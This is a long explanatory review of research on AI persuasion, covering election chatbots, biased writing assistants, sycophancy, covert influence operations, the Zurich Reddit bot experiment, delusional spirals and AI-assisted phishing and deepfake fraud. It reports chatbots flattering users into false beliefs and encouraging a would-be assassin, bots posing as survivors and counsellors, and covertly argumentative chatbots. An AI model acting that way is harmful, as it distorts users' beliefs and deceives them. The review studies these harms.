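A model's political leaning doesn't necessarily change its users' views. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), an early test with American voters, found that Trump supporters tended to support Trump less after subtly pro-Biden answers, while Biden supporters and neutral voters moved towards Biden after strongly pro-Biden ones. This is a correlation, and a chatbot's answers depend partly on what the user asks, so the answers may not have caused the change.

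In a randomized experiment by Aldahoul and colleagues, voters who discussed a policy issue with a model moved towards its position by 3.5 percentage points on average. The whole effect came from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Without that instruction, they found no effect, and the margin of error excluded even the smallest shift they had decided in advance would matter. An earlier version of the paper, *Large language models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, reported effects of up to 5 points "even in information-seeking contexts".

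Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, did find a shift. In their experiment, 616 British adults rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Some then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their views without a chatbot. None of the models had instructions to persuade, but some had instructions to hold a position. Converted to a 100-point scale, the effects were:

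- 4 points towards "not far enough" when the model had no assigned position
- 10 points towards "not far enough" when the model held that position
- 4 points towards "too far" when the model held that one

GPT-4o argued better for the side it already leaned towards. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it engaged with the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed. When it argued the opposite view, it engaged with the reasons of only 25% of those who disagreed, and it changed the subject more often.

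The two experiments may disagree because of how they identified a model's leaning. Aldahoul and colleagues asked for one-word answers, and a model that picks "Support" when it has to choose may set out both sides in a conversation. It may also matter that Frantzi and colleagues tested only GPT-4o and only on feminism, where its leaning may be unusually strong.

Biased chatbot summaries can also influence readers. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about two historical events, either in GPT-4o's default summaries or on Wikipedia. Those who read the summaries expressed more liberal opinions about the events. Wikipedia is a useful comparison because many people would otherwise have read an encyclopedia entry. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a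 chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the original, because the summaries made the reviews sound more positive.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with one of six models from different companies, or chat about travel as a control. The models differed in how accurate and enjoyable people found them, but not significantly in how they changed people's views. The researchers therefore found little sign that each company's chatbot pushes people a different way. If the chatbots did, their effects would partly cancel out across the population.

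Pushing people's opinions in the same direction isn't always harmful. The average opinion changes in the same experiment tended to match those in earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, question experts and discuss an issue in small groups. Some of the influence may therefore come from people learning things that would have changed their minds anyway. Hewitt and colleagues caution that a chatbot could produce the same changes through a different process.

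Developers could also make a chatbot persuasive by accident. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) found that training a model on persuasive text about harmless topics made it more likely to try to persuade people about controversial and harmful ones, even without instructions to do so. A company that trained a chatbot to sell holidays might end up with one that also argues about politics. The paper did not test whether people believed what the model wrote.

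### Writing with a biased assistant

Many people use AI to finish their sentences rather than to discuss politics, but an assistant used this way can still influence their views by making some opinions easier to express than others. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) calls this "latent persuasion". The resulting text may then influence readers who never used the assistant.

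*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people were asked to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. People who had a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

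Williams-Ceci and colleagues extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people, summarised in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting rights for felons. The news aggregator Particle.news, in *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions*, reports that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position by roughly 0.5 points on a five-point scale, even when people did not accept the suggested text. That is about 12% of the scale, similar to the effect of a conversation with a chatbot that is trying to persuade.

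If people's opinions shift even when they don't accept the suggestions, writing the opinion down isn't the only cause. Reading the suggestions may be enough, or people may take them as a sign of what others think.

The researchers built the bias into the assistant, so their results show what a biased assistant could do rather than what existing ones do. But a company could bias a real assistant in the same way, and most participants did not notice the bias.

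### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

These experiments measure the effect of a single session. Fisher found that a few exchanges with a politically biased chatbot shifted opinions, and asks in PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* what would happen if people used one for years. The best evidence so far is Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, but it covers only two months.

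Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
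| Eight weeks of hidden arguments | 0.034 | 1 pp |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 pp |

Eight weeks of hidden arguments had about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument.

The average doesn't show why the effect was so small. It would be about this small if the policy came up with only one user in ten and the hidden arguments moved those users as much as an open conversation would have. The arguments may also have been weak because they had to fit into conversations about something else.

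For the mass-exposure route, the average effect matters, whatever the explanation, and an effect of 1 percentage point is hard to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. The chatbot also argued against whatever each person believed, so the resulting shifts in opinion would partly cancel out. A chatbot owner who wanted to change the result of a vote would have to argue for one side only, and many users would already agree with that side's arguments.

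The explanation matters more for a key individual. A finance minister who uses a chatbot at work might discuss economic policy with it every day, and so would get little protection from a lack of relevant conversations.

### Flattery and certainty

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a sycophantic chatbot raised people's ratings of how right they had been in a conflict by 1.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair it by 0.53 points. People were also more willing to use the sycophantic chatbot again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep some flattery. Rathje and colleagues, cited in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), similarly report that sycophantic AI makes people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme.

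Other experiments suggest that flattery has little effect on which opinion people hold. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people debated a controversial topic with a chatbot that had been given an opinion. The participants' opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's moved towards theirs. Frantzi and colleagues found flattery in 98% of conversations where GPT-4o had no assigned position. Flattery was associated with a stronger feeling that the model agreed and was persuasive, but not with any change of opinion. About nine in ten conversations across the experiment contained flattery, so the researchers had few without it for comparison.

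If flattery strengthened everyone's political views, opinions would spread out. Hewitt and colleagues measured this spread as the standard deviation of opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. On questions about American politics, it rose by 0.11 after the chatbot conversations, which was not significantly more than in the control group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed. In the deliberative polls, the standard deviation had fallen by 0.13 and the gap between the parties had narrowed.

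For political opinions, there is somewhat better evidence that chatbots push people in the same direction than that they strengthen people's existing views. When GPT-4o had no assigned position on feminism, the people who disagreed most with its leaning moved furthest towards it, which brought opinions closer together. But the push is small, and Aldahoul and colleagues could not detect one. The evidence that chatbots strengthen people's certainty is better than the evidence that they strengthen political opinions, especially for personal disputes.

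In an electorate, extra certainty on one side may offset extra certainty on the other, but nothing similar offsets a single leader's certainty. If a president who already favours a missile strike asks a chatbot to check the plan and the chatbot praises it, the president may become more confident and less willing to listen to a general who objects. This could happen even if the chatbot has no aim of its own and isn't exceptionally persuasive. Experiments on quarrels between ordinary people can't show how often it would happen in a government, where officials can challenge the president directly.

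### What people learn from chatbots

People who research a political issue with a chatbot seem to learn about as much as people who use a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated true and false statements about political issues, researched some of the issues with a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe more of the true statements and fewer of the false ones, by almost the same amount. According to the UK AI Security Institute, this held for all four issues and even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

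Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* found a similar result in two nationally representative American experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety. People who used ChatGPT learned more than people with no help and about as much as people who used Google.

These results are evidence against the fear that chatbots will leave voters misinformed, at least when people set out to learn something. They don't rule out a change in opinion. A chatbot that accurately described the drawbacks of immigration but left out its benefits could raise someone's score on a knowledge test and still turn them against immigration.

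### Labels and warnings

Telling people that AI wrote a message does not reliably make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed people policy messages that were labelled as written by AI, labelled as written by a human, or unlabelled. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Although 94.6% of those who saw a label believed it, the labels did not significantly change people's opinions, their judgements of accuracy or their willingness to share the message.

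Williams-Ceci says in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* that warning people about a writing assistant's bias, whether before or after they wrote, also did not reduce the shift in their opinions. This surprised the researchers, because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation in earlier studies.

Labeling a chatbot as AI might even make it more persuasive in conversation. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which every participant talked to a language model, but some believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. One of the topics was whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people might argue back more about a topic they care about.

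## Records of real use: whom persuasive AI reaches

Few people chose to ask a chatbot about the vote before the November 2026 American midterm elections, whereas in experiments researchers decide who talks to a chatbot and what about. Users who wanted help deciding how to vote often asked about contests that get little news coverage, where an answer is more likely to change a vote.

### Voters who ask a chatbot

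Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report a February survey by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. About half of American adults used chatbots, but only 13% got news from them. In October, Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of adults were using chatbots for information about the midterms, or roughly 21 million people. Lee (2026), in *AI 챗봇 선거 정보, 틀린 답보다 빠진 답이 문제다*, lists what those people wanted:

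- candidates' positions on issues (76%)
- a check on something they had heard or read elsewhere (71%)
- candidates' careers and lives (65%)
- suggestions on how to decide their vote (40%)
- details of registration, polling places or postal voting (40%)

The people who wanted suggestions on how to decide therefore make up about 3% of all adults, or more than 8 million people.

Undecided voters, whom campaigns would most like to reach, seem less likely than others to ask chatbots about candidates. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters, in which 15% expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. Only 9% of those who had not decided which party to support for Congress expected to do so, and they planned to use every other source less too.

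Most Americans also say they distrust chatbots on politics. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), only 7% had a lot of trust in what chatbots told them about the government, the lowest figure for any of 15 sources. To check a news story about the midterms, 4% would go to a chatbot first and 37% would search the internet. But search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results, and six in ten adults told Pew they read these. Many more people therefore encounter AI-written political information than go looking for it. In Britain, one in five adults used a chatbot or AI search to find information about recent elections, according to the newsletter Anchor Change. That is much higher than Pew's 8%, which doesn't include AI search.

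Records of conversations don't rely on people's memories of what they did, which can be wrong. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 250,000 conversations from one week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). After the vote, it returned to the subject in *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| Subject | Share of US Claude.ai conversations, before mid-October | Share on Election Day |
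|---|---|---|
| Politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% | About 10% |
| Elections or voting | 0.51% | More than 5% |

In the earlier sample, about 0.01% of conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for. This is far below the 3% of adults in the Pew survey, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Pew counted people and Anthropic counted conversations. A voter who asks for voting advice in one of 200 conversations with Claude would count fully in a survey, but as only one conversation in 200 in Anthropic's data. Pew's question was also broader, since suggestions on how to decide need not include a name. The 0.01% estimate is rough, because it represents only 25 of 250,000 conversations.

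Other data also suggest that people mostly want information. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that 3% of political conversations in April and May ended in advice or a recommendation. Primary elections in eight states in May raised the political share of conversations there by about 20%, compared with 22 states that voted later.

Chatbots may matter most in contests that are not visible in these averages. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or choose in judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often have no settled opinion about a county judge and may find little else to read. A chatbot with a negligible effect on a Senate race could therefore have a noticeable effect further down the ballot.

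NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. The chatbot told him it should not tell him how to vote, but offered to compare the candidates by criteria he chose. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), David Rand, who has run several of the main experiments on AI persuasion, uploaded an hour-long video of a school board candidates' forum to a chatbot, asked which candidates best matched his values and used the answer to decide how to vote. Friends who knew local politics agreed with his reasoning, but Rand warns that chatbots tend to describe candidates through the user's own biases.

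A chatbot can also influence a choice by omitting information. Lee cites a 2026 audit by States United, a non-profit group, in which ChatGPT made no factual errors but left out the list of candidates in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that chatbots still got voting facts wrong and that some recommended candidates.

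Records of Claude use may not represent how people use other chatbots. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that about 4% of American adults used Claude in a given week in spring 2026, while 44% told Pew that they used ChatGPT. None of these records shows how anyone voted, so they measure exposure but not persuasive effect.

### Campaigns that text voters

Some campaigns contacted voters first and used AI to continue the conversation. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* describes the usual method. A human writes and sends a short first text that ends in a question. If the voter replies, an AI system loaded with the campaign's material takes over, answers within seconds and records what the voter cares about. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that some of these systems try to change voters' minds. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who calls himself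 "personally pretty against AI", is one candidate who used them.

The best-documented case is the April 2026 election for Wisconsin's Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, hired the company Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. The first message introduced the sender as a virtual assistant and offered to answer questions about Taylor's record. The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 replied (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026).

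The campaigners reported these figures themselves, and both the group and its vendor had reason to make the project look successful. Even if accurate, the figures imply a small reach. About 0.9% of recipients replied, almost exactly the share who began a chat after seeing the paid Meta advert in Chen and colleagues' experiment. If one in ten of the 10,000 changed their vote, as in the Canadian and Polish election experiments, Taylor would have gained about 1,000 votes. At the American rate of one in 25, she would have gained about 400.

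Taylor won easily, so neither number would have changed the result. In 2019, Brian Hagedorn won a seat on the same court by just under 6,000 votes. Even there, 1,000 switched votes would have changed the margin by only 2,000, which is too little to reverse the result. The calculation is also generous, because a reply could be a single angry word. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether the conversations changed any votes.

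Another vendor's figures are similar. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told NPR that his company had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. He also said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts, so at most about 2% of the people contacted have the long exchanges that most resemble those in experiments. The 5–10% response rate is compatible with one conversation per 100 texts if many voters receive several texts or if the company does not count brief replies as conversations.

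The industry is still small. Convos worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than 100 in 2026. By July it had signed up about half of those. Republicans have adopted the technology faster than Democrats. Some people in political texting doubt that the technology will work. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats use technology, told NPR that campaigns have already overused texts and that AI is a poor way to rescue a channel people hate. Nathan Rifkin, whose company organises for progressive candidates, worries that voters will trick a bot into saying something horrific in a candidate's name.

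California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Developers' rules are sometimes stricter. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) bans the use of the company's products for mass messaging for or against a candidate, so a campaign that wants to text a million voters has to use another developer's model or break OpenAI's rules.

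### Covert influence operations

Governments and political groups also use AI to write posts for fake accounts. Developers look for such operations among their users and publish what they find. In October 2026, Anthropic estimated that about 0.002% of American conversations with Claude broke its election rules, or about five in 250,000. In its review after the election, Anthropic again described misuse as rare.

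Even a few requests can reach a large audience, since one request can produce a post that a million people read. The early evidence on audiences was reassuring. In its first report on covert operations, published in May 2024, OpenAI rated five operations on a six-step scale of impact, and none scored above two. The operations produced plenty of text, but few real people engaged with it.

A case in OpenAI's threat report of February 2026 shows why developers may miss important influence operations. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. The user later asked for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The user's documents described a wider effort with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.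 Those numbers measure how much the operators produced, not how many people they reached, and fake accounts that mostly follow one another may reach no real users.

OpenAI learned of this campaign only because the user returned. Operators who run an open model on private computers leave no record with any developer, and the most competent operators have the strongest reason to work this way. Low figures in developers' reports are therefore good evidence that developers have detected little election abuse on their own products, but weaker evidence about covert persuasion as a whole.

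### Is low use a ceiling?

Sceptics can find support in most of these figures. Simon and Altay argued after the 2024 elections that political messages have small effects and that AI will not change this. They note that even a Democratic review of campaign technology found that AI had not dominated campaigning as predicted. The Wisconsin campaign also fits Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez's argument in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, because software could have talked to all 1.1 million voters but 99% did not answer.

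Their critics reply that slow early adoption does not show where adoption will stop. Caucus AI cites the internet as a precedent. In 1996, 4% of American voters looked for political information online, but 18% did so in 2000 and 29% in 2004. Chatbots may be on a similar path. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans who use them for news and information about the government rose from 6% in 2024 to 11% in 2026. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports that election-related activity peaked at just over 1% of use in the weeks before the 2024 vote. The 2026 figure of more than 5% covers a single day and only the consumer app, so the true growth is probably smaller than it looks.

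The reply works better for chatbots that voters consult than for texts that campaigns send. Better models may not make people more willing to answer a stranger's text, and if more campaigns send texts, each may get fewer answers. But growing use of those chatbots would only increase exposure, and Kalla's eight-week experiment found that hidden arguments had little effect.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

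A team at the University of Zurich measured persuasion among people who did not know they were in an experiment. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum where members post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Members award a "delta" to the writer of any reply that changes their mind, and the researchers used these awards to measure persuasion.

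The team tried three kinds of comment. Generic ones responded only to the post. For personalised ones, a second model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts. The third kind came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. *Can AI Change Your View?*, the team's draft paper, reports that the generic comments earned a delta about 17% of the time, the personalised ones 18% and the third kind 9%. Human commenters earned one about 3% of the time.

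The sixfold advantage is much less impressive than it sounds:

- The human figure is an average over everyone who comments, including people who dash off a sentence. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to a human or an AI.
- Members of this forum have asked strangers to change their minds, which few voters ever do.
- A delta can reward one good point, and nobody checked whether the new opinion lasted.
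- Some of the bots invented personal histories. One claimed to be a rape survivor, another a trauma counsellor and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Their success may have owed as much to false testimony as to argument.

The tiny difference between personalised and generic comments is more informative, because both came from the same system on the same forum. It matches the large survey experiments, in which a few facts about the person being persuaded added almost nothing to the persuasive effect.

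The AI accounts argued on the busy forum for four months, and its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They complained to the university. Users had not agreed to take part, although the researchers told the AI in its instructions that users had given informed consent. The researchers had also profiled people without asking them, and the forum banned undisclosed bots. The university's ethics commission had earlier advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to respect the platform's rules. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university issued a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish.

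### People whom chatbots move very far

In experiments, people's views shift by a few points on average, but a small number of users have changed their beliefs about the world almost completely after long conversations with a chatbot.

*Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (The New York Times, 2025) describes the case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter from near Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he asked ChatGPT a question about the number pi. Over the next three weeks he talked to it for about 300 hours and came to believe that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He asked more than 50 times whether this was real, and ChatGPT kept assuring him that it was. He wrote to government agencies to warn them. He stopped believing it after he described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which told him it was almost certainly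 not real.

A single adviser, ChatGPT, came close to controlling what Brooks believed. A second adviser could still influence him, but only because he thought to ask. Without any plan to deceive him, ChatGPT flattered him and agreed with him, as chatbots also do in experiments, but for weeks instead of minutes.

In other cases the user was already ill. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He was psychotic, and he had wanted to attack the royal family for months before he started using a companion chatbot on the app Replika. He exchanged more than 5,000 messages with the chatbot, and when he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. The chatbot encouraged him, but nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

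Individual cases cannot show how common such influence is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. This is an estimate of how many vulnerable people talk to the chatbot. The number it has harmed could be far lower, because many of them would have had these symptoms anyway.

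Researchers at Anthropic and two universities tried to measure harmful influence more directly in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They used an AI classifier to look for "disempowerment" in about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They define disempowerment as an interaction that leaves people with less accurate beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect their own values.

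| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The chatbot confirms a user's theory that someone is persecuting them | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | It pronounces a user's partner abusive or manipulative | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | It writes a message ending a relationship, ready to send | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder versions occurred in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70. The classifier measured the potential for harm, since it had no data on what people did afterwards. But in some conversations, users returned to say they regretted sending a message Claude had written. Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others, so training a model on user ratings alone could make the problem worse.

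By these estimates, conversations that could severely distort someone's beliefs were about eight times as common as those in which Americans asked Claude how to vote. The ratio is approximate because the two samples come from different months and populations, but it suggests that elections, the subject of most research on AI persuasion, account for only a small part of chatbots' influence.

With mass exposure, even a low rate of harm matters because there are so many conversations. If people have 100 million conversations a day with a chatbot and one in 1,300 could severely distort the user's beliefs, that is about 77,000 such conversations a day. These harms do not cancel out as opposing political shifts do, because a person who becomes convinced they are being persecuted and another who becomes convinced of a miracle cure are both worse off. They also do not add up to a change of government,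 because the delusions are about many different things.

These cases are evidence that a chatbot can greatly change a key individual's beliefs, even if its average effect across people is only a few points. They also show that this does not require superhuman persuasion, even if "superhuman" only means more persuasive than the average person, because agreeing with someone for 300 hours takes more patience than skill. Powerful people also use chatbots. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he often asked ChatGPT and another chatbot for a second opinion.

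The rate of one in 1,300 cannot be applied to prime ministers, because severe cases probably cluster among people who are lonely, ill or in crisis, and most leaders have staff who would notice if they began to talk about a secret discovery. But the chatbots in these cases had no goal. Brooks's chatbot drifted towards whatever kept the conversation agreeable, and where he ended up was largely an accident. These cases therefore cannot show how often a system with the goal of getting a particular decision from a particular person would succeed.

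## Phishing trials and impersonation cases

Criminals can use AI to defraud people who don't use it themselves. They can have it write an email or imitate a voice, and the victim sees only what looks like an ordinary request from a colleague. Some of these victims hold senior posts. In February 2026, fraudsters deceived the chairman of an Italian private bank into ordering transfers worth €95 million.

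The evidence consists of controlled trials and individual cases. The trials mostly test spear phishing, in which someone writes a deceptive message for a specific person to get them to reveal information, pay money or open a link. Researchers send harmless links and count how many people click. The cases mostly involve deepfake impersonation with real money at stake.

### How often people click

The best-known figures come from a small trial in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect marketing emails and randomly divided them into four groups. The link was clicked by 12% of those who received an ordinary scam email, 54% of those who received an email by human experts, 54% of those who received an email an AI system wrote individually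 for them, and 56% of those who received an AI email that a person had checked. The journal version (2026) reports the same rates.

Each group had only about 25 members, so 54% means 13 or 14 people, with a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points either way. Groups of this size are enough to show that the AI emails beat the scam email, but not that AI equals human experts. The experts also had a harder task, because they wrote a single email inviting their whole group to assist with research. They might have done better if they had written to each person separately.

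Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any activity. Heiding and colleagues suggest that the rest may not have read their email, in which case the true click rates would be higher. About 44 people clicked, or 73% of the 60. That percentage is too high, because the researchers counted everyone who clicked as active but counted people who read the email and ignored it only if they claimed their gift card.

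Click rates also vary widely between trials. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports an earlier trial by the same group, with 112 participants. In that trial, 19–28% clicked on a generic email, 30–44% on one written by GPT-4, and 69–79% on one written by experts using a method based on psychology. People clicked on the generic email about twice as often as on the one in the later trial, so a click rate means little without the rate for a comparison message in the same experiment.

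Trials at workplaces have found lower rates. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) tested emails on about 9,000 university employees and found that AI-written emails did as well as human-written ones. About 12% of the 4,477 AI-written emails led to a click, and 5% led the recipient to enter information. The apparent sender seems to matter. When the email appeared to come from the recipient's supervisor, 21% clicked, compared with 5% for a common type of phishing email, although the messages also differed in other ways.

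Older people are frequent targets of fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email and received up to three messages within a few days, which may have made them more careful. Nobody received an email written by a person, so the trial can't show whether AI made the messages more effective. It also doesn't show that older people are harder to fool than the university recruits, because the two trials used different emails.

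### The largest trial of personalised phishing

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university. The researchers could personalise emails only for employees about whom they found public information online, and they divided those people into three groups by how much there was. This table shows the share of each group that clicked:

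| Public information about the employee | Generic email, written by a person | Generic email, written by AI | Personalised email, written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 4.0% | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Least | 3.3% | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Medium | 6.1% | 7.2% | 12.1% |
| Most | 5.3% | 5.6% | 6.3% |

Overall, 330 of the 3,177 personalised AI emails that arrived led to a click, or 10.4%. (The paper reports 10.0% because it divides by the number sent.) Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost triples the click rate, while *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where some of them work, gives a ratio of 2.4.

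Both ratios are probably too high, because most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked on them less often than employees with public information did. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people with public information, and about 6% of them clicked. Compared with that group, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The 6% represents only about 35 clicks, so the true ratio could be between roughly 1.2 and 2.5.

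A senior researcher spent seven minutes on each of 100 personalised emails, and 24 of the 99 that arrived led to a click, a rate about 14 percentage points higher than the AI's. The AI models were small ones that the team ran on its own computers. When the researchers tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles of them than the small models had. The gap in click rates is therefore a poor guide to what the leading models of late 2026 could do.

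The bottom row of the table is the most relevant to powerful people, because a lot of information about them is usually public. Personalisation hardly helped in that row. The models tended to reduce long profiles to generalities, so the emails contained fewer concrete details about the recipient. A better model would probably choose better details, so public figures can't rely on this weakness.

No trial has measured how often politicians click on links in phishing emails. Czybik and colleagues cite a project that generated such emails targeting more than 600 members of the British Parliament, but its author never sent them.

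The university warned its employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the click rates. It also set its spam filter to let the emails through, which could have raised the rates, though probably not by much. The university's security software flagged one of the 3,949 emails when the researchers checked them against it.

An attacker who wants to get into an organisation needs only one employee to click. If 20 employees each have a 6% chance of clicking, independently of one another, the chance that at least one does is 71%. If each has a 10.4% chance, it is 89%. For an attacker who needs one particular minister to click, the chance stays at 6% or 10.4%. A click is only the first step towards stealing information or money, and it is even further from getting a minister to sign an order.

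### Fake executives

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. He was suspicious at first, but Dezeen writes that he felt reassured because the others on the call looked and sounded like people he knew. He then made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million to five bank accounts. Fortune (2024) puts the loss at US$25.6 million and reports that he discovered the fraud when he checked with head office in Britain. Arup confirmed that the fraudsters had used fake voices and images.

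All 15 transfers had gone through by the time police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024). The employee discovered the fraud by checking with head office, and would have prevented the loss by doing so before the first transfer.

The most serious case of 2026 involved a more powerful target, Paolo Molesini, chairman of Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo. According to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), Molesini received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive, Carlo Messina, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the instruction. The fraudsters had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice.

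Molesini told his finance department to arrange the transfers, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong. Fideuram soon noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities, who recovered about €53 million of the €95 million. About €36 million is still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. The figures come from two unnamed sources, and both banks declined to comment. Neither Molesini nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation.

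At both companies, the fraudsters supplied the confirmation as well as the request. The Arup employee had doubts but dropped them after seeing the faces of several colleagues. Molesini heard from a second person, the lawyer, who seemed independent of the first. Calling Messina on a number he already had would have given Molesini an independent check.

In July 2024, a Ferrari executive received messages, and then a call about a confidential deal, from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. Bloomberg reported that, to verify the caller's identity, the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The caller hung up, and Ferrari lost nothing.

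### Fake ministers and officials

Politicians have recognisable voices, and their requests carry authority. In early 2025, fraudsters copied the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked rich Italians to pay ransoms for journalists who had supposedly been kidnapped in the Middle East. ANSA's *Moratti, Menarini, Beretta victims of Crosetto scam* (2025) names three targets who complained to prosecutors: the oil businessman Massimo Moratti, the family that owns the drug company Menarini, and the Beretta firearms family. Only Moratti had paid, and he lost about €1 million. The fraudsters also contacted the fashion designer Giorgio Armani and Prada's Patrizio Bertelli.

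The fraudsters asked Moratti for another million, according to ANSA's *Crosetto fraud suspect has grave criminal record history* (2025). ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025) reports that investigators found his money in a Dutch bank account and blocked the account. He later got the money back. The copy of the minister's voice was convincing, but it failed with at least two of the three targets who complained.

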